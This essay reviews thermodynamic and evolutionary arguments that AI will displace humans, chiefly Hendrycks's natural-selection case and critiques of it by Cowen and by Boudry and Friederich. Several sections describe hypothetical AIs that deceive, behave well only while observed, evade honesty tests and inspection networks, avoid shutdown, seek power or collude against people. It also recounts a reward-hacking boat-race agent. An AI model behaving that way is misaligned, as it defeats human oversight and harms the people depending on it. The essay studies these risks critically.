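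The final current came within about 3 percent of the calculated maximum, which Han and colleagues count as support for the hypothesis. But the total power in such a circuit is V²/(R + r), where V is the supply voltage, R the fixed resistance and r the resistance of the vials, so the maximum is reached when r falls to zero. A copper wire across the electrodes would bring the circuit just as close to that maximum without any evolution. Silver chains also don't copy themselves, so there is no heredity and no natural selection in Lewontin's sense. The structures did compete, though, which bears on the question of replacement. One starved the other when both needed the same scarce supply, and they coexisted when the supply was plentiful.

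The experiment also shows that whether a system maximises entropy production can depend on where one draws its boundary. Heat production inside a vial peaks when r equals R. As the chain conducts better still, heat production falls inside the vial but keeps rising in the whole circuit. Anyone who applies the idea to technology therefore has to say whether the system is a data centre, an economy or the planet.

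Han and colleagues acknowledge a further danger, which is that one can always call whatever rate of entropy production a system reaches the maximum that the constraints allowed. They avoided this by calculating the maximum in advance, which is easy for a circuit but practically impossible for a civilisation. In *Beyond fatalism*, the philosophers Merlo and Barandiaran (2024) make the same point against the systems theorist Rod Swenson, who argued that nature always selects the available paths that use up energy differences fastest. Swenson's example was a warm house in winter, which loses heat slowly through its walls and quickly once a window is open. Merlo and Barandiaran ask who opened the window. The temperature difference can't open it, and people design houses to keep heat in. One still has to explain which paths are available, and that requires studying builders and householders.

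### Haff's technosphere

Peter Haff, a physicist and geologist at Duke University, offers another reason for thinking that people don't control technology. He calls the worldwide network of people and their artefacts the technosphere, and classes it with the atmosphere and the biosphere. It includes phones, power stations, farms, armies, legal treatises and most people. In *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene*, Haff (2014) sums up its behaviour in six rules. One, the rule of impotence, is that most people can't significantly influence large technological systems.

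Haff (2023), in *Technosphere*, assumes that every system has an "intrinsic purpose", which is to survive, though he doesn't mean that it is conscious or intends anything. A system can survive only if its parts support it, so the technosphere has to provide for people and reward or compel them to keep it supplied with energy. For example, an office worker gets a salary, buys food and a car, and helps to keep both the oil industry and the office going. Haff adds that when energy is abundant, the system has more ways to increase its energy use than to hold it steady.

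He sees a dilemma in this, because people need to use more and more energy to improve their lives and prepare for disasters, but no system can increase its energy use forever. New problems such as cyber weapons and climate change may also arrive faster than people can adapt.

Haff is right that nobody designed the whole network and that one person can rarely change it, but it doesn't follow as clearly that humans lack control over it. Most people can't change a tax rate by themselves either, but parliaments change tax rates every year. In a passage that Merlo and Barandiaran quote, Haff doubted that treaties and regulations could restrain fossil fuel use for long, and thought they might look like "rules made to be broken". Many such rules have disappointed, but the price of coal and the short terms of politicians can explain that without any physical law.

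His account also doesn't imply that machines will replace people. People are essential components of the technosphere as he describes it, and he expects it to lose its coherence if they can no longer perform their role. AI would change this only if it could keep the network running without them, including the mines, power lines and chip factories. Mendes (2021) considers what a lasting technosphere would mean for our species in *Does the Sustainability of the Anthropocene Technosphere Imply an Existential Risk*.

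### From entropy to extinction

A version of the argument that has circulated online goes all the way from the second law to the end of human existence as we know it. It makes three assumptions:

1. The second law of thermodynamics holds.
2. If we divide the universe into two regions, we can treat each as a separate thermodynamic system.
3. The universe is closed and tends towards maximum entropy "optimally", much as water takes the path of least resistance down a mountain.

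Life creates order in its own region and disorder elsewhere. According to this argument, total entropy rises faster and faster as life spreads, so a universe that maximises entropy should favour whatever creates local order and multiplies fastest. Software copies itself far more easily than people have children, and computer viruses can cross the world in hours. On this view, AI will therefore overtake us and the universe will favour it.

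The first assumption is about as safe as anything in physics. The second is a reasonable approximation for many purposes, such as treating the Earth separately from its surroundings, provided one keeps track of the energy passing between the regions. The derivation built on it tracks this energy incorrectly. It has heat flowing into the living region while that region's entropy falls by the heat divided by its temperature, but a region that takes in heat gains entropy.

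The third assumption combines two claims, that the universe is closed and that it approaches maximum entropy "optimally". The universe may well be closed, but the second law doesn't support the claim about optimality. The law fixes the direction of change, but not its speed or route. For example, a library book and the air around it could release a good deal of energy by burning, but the book yellows slowly for centuries unless something ignites it. Both outcomes raise total entropy, and the law doesn't favour the faster one.

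The comparison with water illustrates the problem. Water on a mountain flows downhill from wherever it is, and if it reaches a hollow, it forms a lake. It may stay there for ten thousand years, even if a short tunnel through the rock would take it to the sea in an afternoon.

Even if the third assumption were true, the conclusion would still need a reason why AI's success must come at our expense. Bacteria multiply far faster than people do, but they haven't driven us to extinction. It is also unclear whether copying software creates much order in the thermodynamic sense. Setting a terabyte of random bits to known values lowers entropy by less than a ten-billionth of a joule per kelvin. Freezing a litre of water lowers the water's entropy by about 1,200 joules per kelvin, more than ten trillion times as much. If the universe favoured local order for its own sake, it would favour freezing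 water over copying software.

One remedy proposed alongside the argument is to measure AI progress by how well AI reduces entropy locally, and to keep that ability below the human level. This measure would rate an ice rink, which lowers the entropy of water by freezing it, as more dangerous than a chatbot that could deceive everyone on Earth.

In *The Entropy Principle, and the Influence of Sociological Pressures on SETI*, Bozhilov and Forgan (2018) tried to simulate a link between entropy and the fate of civilisations. They hypothesised that evolution tends to produce technological civilisations because these raise entropy so efficiently, and that self-destruction is generally the most effective way of raising it. They simulated the galaxy 30 times with this hypothesis and 30 times without it. The number of communicating civilisations rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error.

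The simulation used the hypothesis that entropy drives evolution only in a formula for the probability that a young civilisation destroys itself, so it didn't test the hypothesis. For a civilisation that develops at the average speed, the formula gives a probability of about 14 percent, compared with 50 percent in the baseline. Fewer civilisations therefore destroyed themselves in the version with the formula, even though entropy was supposed to favour self-destruction.

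### How much of the Earth's energy AI could account for

If dissipation decided what flourishes on Earth, we would expect technology to account for a noticeable share of that dissipation. The table compares some energy flows in terawatts (trillions of watts). The figures for winds, photosynthesis and people are from *Empowering the Earth system by technology* (Kleidon, 2020). The first row follows from the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, about 1,361 watts per square metre, and the roughly 30 percent that the Earth reflects. The last row illustrates scale and is not a measured total.

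| Energy flow | Rate (TW) | Compared with absorbed sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight that the Earth absorbs | about 120,000 | 100% |
| Generation of winds | about 1,000 | 0.8% |
| Photosynthesis | about 220 | 0.2% |
| Human energy use in 2017 | 18 | 0.015% |
| Human metabolism | 0.8 | 0.0007% |
| 100 data centres using 1 gigawatt each | 0.1 | 0.00008% |

A hundred one-gigawatt data centres would use about half a percent as much energy as humanity did in 2017, and less than a millionth of what the Earth absorbs from the Sun. Nearly all of that sunlight turns into heat with or without computers, and all human activity accounts for only a tiny share of the planet's total energy dissipation.

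Kleidon's figures also show that people produce about 22 times as much entropy outside their bodies as inside. Sawada and Toma's ratio of more than two thousand is therefore too high.

A defender of the thermodynamic view could fairly answer that today's share matters less than how fast it is growing, and data centres have been growing quickly. But people build them to earn money or gain power from AI, and they build where chips, permits and grid connections are available, with hardly any regard for total dissipation. A data centre that runs on solar power may barely change that total, because, as Zhu and Zhu themselves point out, solar and wind power only redirect energy that would have become heat anyway. The planetary heat limit that concerns them is also some way off, since human energy use would have to grow about 67-fold to equal one percent of absorbed sunlight.

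Kleidon, who studies the thermodynamics of the Earth, believes that the atmosphere works close to its maximum power, but he is hopeful about technology. At present people mostly consume free energy that other processes have produced, by eating plants and burning fossil fuels. Solar panels could let people produce free energy themselves. Plants convert less than 3 percent of the energy in sunlight, while ordinary panels convert about 20 percent. Panels covering about 400,000 square kilometres of barren land, an area slightly larger than Germany, could have met all human energy demand in 2017. People could also use the extra energy to desalinate seawater and grow more food, which would reduce the pressure to clear forests.

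Merlo and Barandiaran largely agree, though they warn that mining, making and transporting a panel disturbs the environment far more than growing a tree does. They also argue that, for the planet as a whole, maximum power means a cool, living Earth with plenty of oxygen in the air and carbon stored in plants and rocks, rather than burning everything as fast as possible. Burning fossil fuels moves the planet away from that state, so even someone who accepts a maximum principle could use it to argue for protecting the biosphere.

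Kleidon stresses that the future he describes depends on people making sensible choices. The physics also does not determine who would benefit, since the same panels could power hospitals or a colony of machines that did not need people.

### Whether Friston's principle helps

Karl Friston's free energy principle does not support this view. Although it too describes organisms as minimising "free energy", it refers to variational free energy, which implies nothing about energy use. Merlo and Barandiaran set the principle aside in a footnote for this reason.

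The two ideas conflict in one respect. A system that keeps its surprise low over a long time keeps its observations within a narrow, familiar range, as a body does by holding its temperature near 37°C. Friston's principle therefore suits things that maintain a steady state, and it fits poorly with a technosphere whose energy use keeps rising.

### Statistical patterns in the evolution of AI architectures

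In *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, Spiro (2026) asks whether neural network designs change in the same statistical patterns as living things, and suggests that the explanation is ultimately thermodynamic.

Spiro collected 935 ablation experiments from 161 publications. In an ablation, researchers remove or alter one component of a model and measure how its performance changes, much as a geneticist might disable a gene. The main analysis covers 568 experiments that removed a whole component. Of these removals, 68 percent reduced performance, 19 percent made little difference and 13 percent improved it. Most effects were small, but a few were very large. After rescaling, the distribution of effects resembled those for mutations in fruit flies and yeast. On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest gap between the cumulative curves was 0.07 for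 fruit flies and 0.09 for yeast.

Spiro also counted 125 named architectures that appeared between 2012 and 2024. Their cumulative number followed an S-shaped curve that levels off at about 142, with bursts of new designs in 2017 and 2021. Fourteen features, including attention (which lets a model weigh some parts of its input more heavily than others), each had three to five independent inventors. Biologists see similar bursts in the fossil record, and they find that eyes also evolved independently more than once.

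The match with biology is weaker than it sounds. For most of the organisms, Spiro had access only to published summaries and generated artificial data from them, so the curves for flies and yeast are reconstructions. One number describing the shape of the harmful effects is 0.65 for AI. Spiro places it within a biological range of 0.2 to 0.6, but it is slightly above that range.

Spiro uses the 13 percent rate of beneficial changes as evidence that engineers do better than blind mutation, for which the rates run from about 1 to 6 percent. The 13 percent figure depends heavily on how Spiro gathered the data. A person collected 140 of the experiments by hand, all of them removals of components, and none improved performance. A language model extracted the rest from papers. This implies that about 17 percent of the removals it extracted were improvements. Spiro thinks the hand-collected sample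 missed the beneficial cases, which is possible, but extraction errors could produce the same difference.

Spiro makes four predictions that others could test:

- New architectures will appear more slowly as their number approaches 142, and any future bursts will be smaller than those of 2017 and 2021.
- Researchers in new fields, such as robotics, will reinvent attention and normalisation (a way of keeping signals inside a network at a steady scale).
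- The shape number will stay between 0.4 and 0.7.
- The share of beneficial changes will rise as AI helps to design AI.

The first is the boldest because it allows only about 17 more architectures. The third is fairly safe because the range already contains the measured value.

None of this needs a thermodynamic explanation. Spiro writes the trade-off between performance and robustness as F = E − TS and says the observed patterns can follow from this formula, but does not derive them. E here stands for poor performance rather than energy, and none of the comparisons involves the energy a model uses. Spiro also considers a simpler explanation, that any machine made of interdependent parts would behave this way. Removing a random part from an airliner will usually make it somewhat worse, occasionally cause a disaster and once in a while improve it. Tests in which programmers deliberately damage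 software show a similar lopsided pattern. Spiro answers that the bursts and the repeated inventions are harder to explain this way, but fashion, shared conferences and a common set of problems could account for much of both.

The study gives some support to the claim that technology evolves, and its account of selection is more concrete than its thermodynamics. Spiro compares a neural network to a virus that lives entirely off its host, because the network's fitness depends completely on how people judge it.

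## Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection favours AIs

If an AI's fitness depends on how people judge it, one might expect selection to produce AIs that people like. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, expects nearly the opposite. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition between companies and between armies will spread AIs that deceive people, gain power and avoid being switched off, even if hardly anyone wants such AIs. An appendix briefly mentions AIs using more free energy, but no step of the argument depends on thermodynamics. The steps are:

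1. Populations of AIs will meet Lewontin's conditions, so natural selection will act on them.
2. Competition and fast turnover will make this selection intense, perhaps strong enough to overwhelm developers' safety measures.
3. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and the mechanisms that make animals cooperate won't make AIs cooperate with humans.
4. The most influential AIs will therefore tend to be selfish.
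5. Once selfish AIs are more capable than people, people will lose control of their future.

Hendrycks regards the first step as practically assured. In his view, this leaves only the question of how intense selection will be.

### How AIs would meet the conditions for selection

The first condition is variation. Hendrycks doubts that a single AI will become all-powerful almost overnight, and expects many AIs to improve side by side. An army, a bank and a student want different things from AI, so developers will adapt models to each of them. Variety also makes a population more robust. Farmers, for example, sow several kinds of seed so that one disease can't destroy the whole field.

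Hendrycks calls heredity "retention", which requires only that each generation somewhat resemble the last. Developers can copy a model's weights, adjust them for a new task or train a new model to imitate an old one. Even when they train a model from scratch, they usually reuse architectures, data and training environments that worked before.

AIs differ in fitness because people adopt some more widely than others, as they do with phones. Hendrycks gives the example of Microsoft's browser Internet Explorer, which the company retired in 2022. Microsoft now promotes Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Google's more successful Chrome.

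Many harmless things also pass these tests, including Hendrycks's own examples of languages, musical genres and car designs. He explains that cars aren't agents, that political parties can't exist without people and that many other evolving things don't compete closely with us. The danger therefore comes from AIs that could act as agents, exist without people and compete closely with us.

Lewontin's conditions also leave the direction of change open. Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait, z, changes from one generation to the next. If v is a variant's fitness divided by the average fitness, and d is the change in the trait between a variant and its successors, then

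change in average z = Cov(v, z) + E(vd),

where Cov is the covariance (how far two quantities rise and fall together) and E is the average over all variants.

Suppose that half of all AI purchasing assistants ask for approval before 80 percent of purchases, and the other half before 20 percent. If companies make twice as many copies of the less cautious kind, it forms two-thirds of the next generation. The average rate of asking then falls from 50 to 40 percent, so the covariance is minus 10 percentage points. If developers also retrain every new assistant to ask 10 points more often, the second term cancels this fall and the average stays at 50 percent. If companies instead prefer the cautious kind by the same margin, and developers don't retrain the assistants, the average rises to 60 percent.

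The equation applies equally to all three cases. In his appendix, Hendrycks states Lewontin's conditions more exactly, requiring that successors retain the variation without "developmental bias". Developers who retrain each generation to be more cautious would introduce such a bias.

### Why companies and armies would hand over decisions

The second step of Hendrycks's argument requires competition to push people towards less caution. In his May 2023 TIME essay, *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, he describes a chief executive who acquires an AI assistant. At first it drafts emails and suggests purchases. It does this better than the employees, so the executive lets it run the whole inbox and buy things from the company's bank account.

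The AI makes no mistakes for months, and checking its work begins to look like a waste of money. The executive gives it broader tasks, such as designing a product or planning a marketing campaign. Competitors that use AI less fall behind, which encourages the executive to delegate still more. Eventually the executive is in charge mostly in name, and much the same has happened at every company that survived.

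The argument so far doesn't require a selfish assistant, since people would hand over most decisions even to an honest and obedient one. Selfishness arises from differences between assistants. In the 2023 paper, one company tells its AI never to break the law, and a less responsible one tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI has all the options of the first, plus a few illegal ones. If it uses those only when they are profitable, it will earn more, and other companies will copy it.

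How much more it earns depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a misleading advertisement brings in an extra $1 million and the fine is $5 million. On average, the company gains $500,000 if the chance of being caught is 10 percent and loses $500,000 if it is 30 percent. An AI that judged these odds well would still never do worse than the law-abiding one, as Hendrycks says, but good enough policing could reduce its advantage to almost nothing.

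Armies face the same pressure with more at stake. Hendrycks imagines commanders who believe they will certainly lose a war if they keep their weapons under close human control while the enemy doesn't. In his example, giving AI more autonomy carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If the commanders regard losing control as less than ten times as bad as losing the war, they may take the risk. The enemy can reason the same way. If both sides take the risk and the two risks are independent, there is a 19 percent chance that at least one side loses control, and neither side has gained an advantage.

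Fast turnover would strengthen these pressures. Hendrycks writes that AIs able to edit their own code could pass through many generations in minutes. He also points out that computer chips run at least a million times faster than neurons, so an AI might do 11 days of thinking in a second. But developers now release new models weeks or months apart, and generations could last minutes only if AIs rewrote and replaced themselves.

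Hendrycks cites as historical evidence how AI has changed since 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion using explicit rules that people could inspect. Twenty years later, AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and its reasoning was much harder to follow. Language models then acquired abilities that their developers hadn't planned. With each change, performance improved and people understood the systems less. This is good evidence that developers will give up some safety for performance, but it doesn't show that the systems became more selfish.

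### What "selfish" means in the argument

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it increases a system's own propagation, often at the expense of others, whatever the system intends. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. About a quarter of cub deaths happen this way, and the lions don't need to understand genetics or bear the cubs any ill will.

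Many ordinary uses of AI count as selfish under this definition. Hendrycks includes an AI that does someone's job and leaves that person unemployed. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, adds AIs that help people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand. The definition would also cover the power loom, which put weavers out of work but could not have taken over the government.

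Hendrycks often judges selfishness at the level of information. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is an altruist as an individual. But its death protects its sisters and the queen, who share much of its genetic information, so that information counts as selfish. *Evolutionary Pressures*, a section of Hendrycks's later textbook on AI safety, also treats information as the level that matters for AI. On this view, nearly anything that natural selection spreads counts as selfish. This makes the third step true almost by definition, but we can infer little from it about how AIs will treat people.

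Behaviour can be selfish in the evolutionary sense without being selfish in the ordinary sense. A mother who gets up at night to feed her baby helps her genes to spread, and she also loves the baby. Similarly, if people keep and copy AIs that really care about them, caring about people is selfish in the evolutionary sense.

Hendrycks expects something worse mainly because an AI could pretend to care. It might behave well while people were watching and do as it liked afterwards. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly reduced emissions only during official tests. People would then select for the appearance of kindness, and real kindness would spread only if pretending was difficult or disadvantageous.

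### Why animal cooperation wouldn't protect people

Animals often help one another, and people are particularly good at it. Hendrycks reviews the main explanations for this behaviour and argues that none of them would make powerful AIs help us.

Direct reciprocity means helping those who are likely to help in return. Vampire bats, for example, share blood with group members that have failed to feed. In the simplest models, helping benefits the helper when the chance of meeting again is greater than what the helper gives up divided by the value of the returned favour. If the helper gives up 1 unit and the favour is worth 3, the chance must be above one in three. If the favour is worth only half of what the helper gives up, the helper loses out however often the two meet. Hendrycks expects human favours to lose their value to AIs as AIs become much more capable than we are. He notes that people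 seldom cooperate with ravens, which have little to offer us.

Indirect reciprocity works through reputation, since others are more willing to help someone known to be helpful. Hendrycks thinks that AIs might care about their reputations among other AIs, whose help would be worth having, while people would be "left out in the cold". This assumes that AIs wouldn't judge one another by how they treated people, but they might do so if an AI that cheated its human partners seemed likely to cheat other AIs too.

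Kin selection explains why animals take risks for their relatives. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when a gene for helping will spread. His rule is

rB > C,

where C is the cost to the helper and B is the benefit to the recipient, both measured in expected offspring. Relatedness, r, is roughly the chance that the two share the gene through common descent. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

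Suppose a gazelle spots a lion and calls out to warn the others. The call draws attention to the gazelle and leaves it with 0.2 fewer offspring on average. If the call lets its siblings have 0.6 more offspring, rB is 0.3, which is more than 0.2, so calling spreads. If the others are cousins, rB is only 0.075, and it is better to slip away quietly. Calling would spread only if the benefit to cousins were more than 1.6 offspring.

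Kin selection favours helping a relative when the relative's gain, multiplied by their relatedness, exceeds the helper's loss. Two identical copies of an AI model have a relatedness of 1, so kin selection would favour one giving up 10 hours of computing time so that the other gains 11. An AI and a person have a relatedness of about zero, so it would not favour an AI making sacrifices for people, however much they benefit. An AI may have learned a great deal from human writing, but keeping the writers alive doesn't copy its weights. Kin selection would therefore make AIs favour one another over humans.

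Hendrycks reverses Hamilton's rule in his paper, writing that kin selection operates when the ratio of cost to benefit is greater than relatedness. Taken literally, this would make AIs help unrelated humans at any cost. His lecture slides, also called *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, state the rule correctly, and the error doesn't affect his conclusion.

Group selection could favour cooperation if groups whose members help one another outcompete groups whose members don't. But Hendrycks argues that AIs would do better on their own unless people contributed something to a mixed group. He compares this to a jury, which may judge better than one expert but wouldn't improve by adding toddlers. Competition between groups can also make them crueller to outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, are often kind within their own troop but vicious towards other troops.

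The slides add commerce, which gives even strangers a reason to cooperate, and a mechanism named after Simon, in which individuals benefit from conforming to a society because they learn from its other members. Hendrycks expects both to weaken as AIs have less to gain from our goods and knowledge. This is slightly hasty about commerce, because trade can benefit even a side that is better at everything, by letting it spend its time on what it does best. But the weaker side may not earn enough to live on. People need food, land and energy, and AIs might be able to outbid them for the land and energy.

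The last possibility is that more intelligent AIs would also be more moral. Hendrycks says we could rely on this only if we believed that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for humans, and that AIs would act on them. If each of these claims had an 80 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true would be only about half.

He is particularly doubtful about the second. A utilitarian AI, which aims for the greatest total pleasure, might replace people with digital minds that produce more pleasure from the same energy. An AI that followed Kant might refuse to kill or deceive us but do nothing to help us live well. People who try to design a fair society without knowing their own place in it rarely imagine being a cow, and an AI doing the same exercise might never imagine being human.

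Reciprocity and trade would protect people only while AIs needed them, and the same limit applies to Butler's reason for expecting machines to be kind. The argument that AIs would be selfish therefore relies on the separate claim that AI could persist without us. Hendrycks assumes this will eventually be true and does not examine it in detail.

### How this differs from fear of a single badly designed AI

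Much of the earlier writing about AI risk concerned one extremely powerful system with a badly chosen goal. In the best-known example, someone asks an AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it takes over the world to do so. Hendrycks thinks such an AI would do poorly among many others, because it would waste resources on paperclips while its competitors used theirs to become more useful or powerful.

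Hendrycks expects many AIs to gradually take over work and decisions from people, a process he compares to an invasive species. It doesn't require a single moment of rebellion or any intent to harm, though some of the AIs may intend harm. Building one perfectly safe AI wouldn't solve the problem, because other developers could build less scrupulous AIs that spread further.

Even safe AIs could produce a bad result together. Hendrycks uses the economist Thomas Schelling's model, in which neighbourhoods can become highly segregated even if everyone in them would like some diversity. Similarly, each fishing crew may want the fish to survive but still catch as many as it can, because one crew's restraint makes little difference.

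Hendrycks's argument overlaps with that of earlier writers, who argued that an AI with almost any goal would seek power and self-preservation because both help it to achieve the goal. Hendrycks adds that selection would spread these traits wherever they appeared. But he also warns against treating them as universal, since an animal may leave more descendants by giving resources to its young, or even by dying for them.

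His more extreme prediction is "fitness convergence". If AIs can edit their own values, he argues, those that care only about spreading will outcompete those that also care about beauty, pleasure or friendship, until all the successful AIs value only fitness. This would follow if competition never eased and every other value made an AI less able to spread. There is some reason to doubt the prediction, since people still write poems and look after strangers after a very long period of natural selection.

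### Hendrycks's remedies and their weaknesses

Hendrycks doesn't think any single remedy would be enough. He compares remedies to slices of Swiss cheese, which together can block the light if their holes are in different places. If three remedies each independently missed one dangerous AI in ten, only one in a thousand would get past all three. But an AI that was good at deception might get past them all in the same way.

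One set of remedies concerns the objectives that developers reward AIs for meeting during training. An AI can satisfy an objective without doing what its designers wanted. In one experiment, an AI learned to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets. It went round in circles hitting the same three targets, crashed into other boats and caught fire, and still scored higher than AIs that completed the course. Objectives that work as intended can also do harm, for example if people rely on helpful AI so much that they forget how to do things themselves.

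Hendrycks suggests a simulated "moral parliament" to avoid committing an AI to one idea of the good. If people thought that utilitarianism had a 40 percent chance of being right, it would get 40 percent of the delegates, and the AI would follow whatever the delegates agreed on. Utilitarian delegates might give up the idea of replacing humans if the Kantians accepted a duty to make humans happy. But a parliament would not reduce the danger from an AI that only pretended to accept its objective.

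Limits inside the AI might prevent harmful behaviour that its objectives don't. Developers could require honesty, add an "artificial conscience" that blocks immoral actions, or use other neural networks to inspect the AI for hidden plans. Hendrycks worries that selection would favour AIs that evade each of these. An honesty test can't detect an AI that has deceived itself, as people often do. In one survey he cites, 94 percent of academics placed themselves in the top half of their field. The networks may also be too complicated to inspect properly.

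His third remedy is institutions. Human groups have often joined forces against would-be tyrants, and Hendrycks proposes that cooperative AIs, together with people, could restrain selfish ones. He calls this alliance a "Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. It would fail if one AI became stronger than all the others combined, or if the AIs conspired against us. Keeping people in the alliance would also be hard if they had little to contribute. Developers might design AIs that couldn't work properly unless people were doing well, but Hendrycks suspects that AIs would eventually evolve to lose this dependence.

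He also wants governments to regulate AI as strictly as aviation and to make treaties like those on nuclear weapons. Competition weakens such measures because it gives every country and company a reason to do less than it promised. In his conclusion, he calls for more safety research and for cooperation on an unprecedented scale. He also opposes giving AIs rights in the next several decades, because rights would limit people's ability to decide which AIs spread.

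### Tyler Cowen's objection

The economist Tyler Cowen replied in a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* He asked why Hendrycks, who by Cowen's account put the chance of doom above 80 percent, relied on verbal arguments when he could have adapted one of the many formal models from biology and economics. Cowen suggested two things that any such model should include.

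The first is that people will copy and recommend AIs that please them, at least early on. Users preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, and Cowen pointed out that he didn't look for ruthlessness when hiring research assistants. The second is that people can give AIs incentives, as they do with employees. An owner who can't watch a manager can charge a fixed fee and let the manager keep the remaining profit, so that the manager bears the whole cost of laziness. Cowen thought this might work perfectly with AIs that didn't mind risk, and fairly well with those that did.

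The complaint about models is justified. Hendrycks names forces that push towards selfishness and forces that push against it, but without a model he can't say which will be stronger. The paper also contains no calculation that would lead to a figure such as 80 percent. Kenneth Harris has since built a formal model of AI evolution, and Lo and Zhao have built another.

Cowen is less fair in suggesting that Hendrycks ignores human choices. The paper lists both being useful to users and *appearing* useful among the traits likely to spread. People may enjoy an AI that flatters them or an app that keeps them scrolling, and regret it later. Hendrycks also argues that people under pressure don't choose freely. If a company adopts a ruthless AI because it would otherwise go bankrupt, he regards that as natural selection, even though a person made the decision. Boudry and Friederich think that human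 control over the breeding of AIs makes much more difference than Hendrycks allows.

The contract proposal has a larger gap. A contract with a manager works because the manager wants the money and can't just take it. An AI with access to the company's bank account might not need to earn anything. Cowen limits both of his suggestions to an early period, and Hendrycks agrees that AIs would have reasons to cooperate while they were about as capable as people. They disagree mainly about whether choices made then would affect what happens later.

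### What Hendrycks has said since

Hendrycks later became an adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, although his organisation's newsletter had warned that a new Musk venture would probably increase competition. He told TIME that the warning still applied: "I think competitive pressures are the largest risk factor."

In *Eigenism*, Hendrycks (2026) proposes a different kind of remedy, based on an ethical theory in which an agent cares about others according to how much of its own identity they share. The agent tries to maximise the sum of c × w over everyone, where w is an individual's wellbeing and c is that individual's connectedness to the agent, from 0 to 1. The formula is much like Hamilton's rule, with connectedness in place of relatedness. Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AIs would have no kinship with us, but he now suggests creating some through long relationships and shared memories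 that would make human flourishing part of an AI's own interest.

His method for calculating c divides the credit for each piece of information equally among everyone who holds it. Suppose an AI's identity consists of 100 equal pieces, 20 of which are memories it shares with only one user. The user gets half the credit for those 20, so c is 0.1 for the user and 0.9 for the AI. The AI would then accept the user losing 8 units of wellbeing in return for gaining 1 unit itself. It would give almost no weight to strangers. *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* objects that the theory ignores anyone who shares no information with the agent, even if they are conscious and can suffer.

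*Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an AI Frontiers essay that recommends Eigenism, criticises those who would welcome replacement. It accuses accelerationists of surrendering to "fitness-maximization", and treats utilitarians who would make way for happier AIs as a greater danger. It quotes the researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 5 percent of AI professionals accept human extinction because they think AIs will be fitter, and about 10 percent because they think AIs will be morally superior. These figures are Critch's own estimates, not survey results.

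Hendrycks now predicts that highly capable AIs will naturally come to care about connected wellbeing. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier prediction that competition would leave AIs valuing only fitness. If an AI spends part of its computing time looking after old friends, a competitor that spends all of its time spreading could overtake it, unless the friends help the AI spread or someone restrains the competitor.

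## The reply that AI is bred like a domestic animal

In *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that AI development is more like breeding than like evolution in the wild, so what AIs become would depend largely on what their breeders want. They use dogs as an example against Hendrycks, who expects selection to make AIs selfish. People have controlled which dogs may breed for thousands of years, and most dogs are much gentler than wolves, even though dog breeding meets all three of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection.

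The paper grew partly out of a disagreement between its two authors, Friederich and Boudry, who had been trying to persuade each other for years. Friederich was much more worried about AI than Boudry. By the end, Friederich was less worried about evolution, though still worried about other dangers, and Boudry took the evolutionary scenarios more seriously.

### Darwinian spaces

Lewontin's conditions only sort populations into those that can evolve by natural selection and those that can't. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed a finer classification in a 2009 book. O'Connor (2012), in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, a review of the book, explains that he thought the usual definitions were trying to do two jobs at once: to cover every real case and to describe clearly how selection works. He instead gave each population a position in an imaginary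 space, which has one dimension for each property that matters. His list, which he called incomplete, has five:

- how faithfully offspring inherit their parents' traits
- how much the members of the population vary
- how far one member's success comes at the expense of others
- how smooth the "fitness landscape" is, meaning whether small changes in a trait cause only small changes in fitness
- how far success depends on an individual's own characteristics, such as the length of its legs, and not on accidents such as lightning

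Populations that score high on these dimensions are paradigm cases of natural selection, and can evolve complicated new structures such as eyes. Other populations are marginal cases. Boudry and Friederich's examples include empires, which are marginal because a successful empire grows by conquering its neighbours but doesn't reproduce.

*Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011) is a set of reviews with Godfrey-Smith's replies. In it, the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes what happens at the low end of several dimensions. If copying is too inaccurate, a population loses useful traits faster than it gains them. If the fitness landscape is too rugged, the population gets stuck on a poor design because every small change makes things worse. If success is mostly accidental, traits become common or rare by chance.

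A population can also become less Darwinian over time, which Godfrey-Smith calls "de-Darwinizing". The distant ancestors of our cells lived separately and competed. Our skin cells still divide and pass on their genes, but however well a skin cell divides, it will have no descendants in the next generation of people, because only eggs and sperm do. De-Darwinizing can fail, as when a cell becomes cancerous and multiplies at the body's expense.

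The dimensions are hard to measure. O'Connor imagines one population whose fitness landscape is moderately smooth everywhere, and another whose landscape is half flat and half rugged. Both could have the same average smoothness but evolve quite differently. Godfrey-Smith accepts that the space is mainly an aid to thinking, so nobody can use it to calculate how likely AIs are to become selfish.

### Where AI development falls

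Natural selection needs copying that is accurate but not perfect. When cells copy DNA, they first make about one error per 100,000 letters. They then correct most of these, typically leaving fewer than one error per 10 billion letters, which is less than one per copy of the human genome. A computer can copy a file of weights with no errors, which leaves no differences between the copies for selection to act on.

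The variation must have another source, and Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks doesn't make clear whether that source is copying errors or designers. This is a little harsh, since he does describe developers adapting models for different customers. But if developers supply most of the variation, AI is already fairly unlike the paradigm case.

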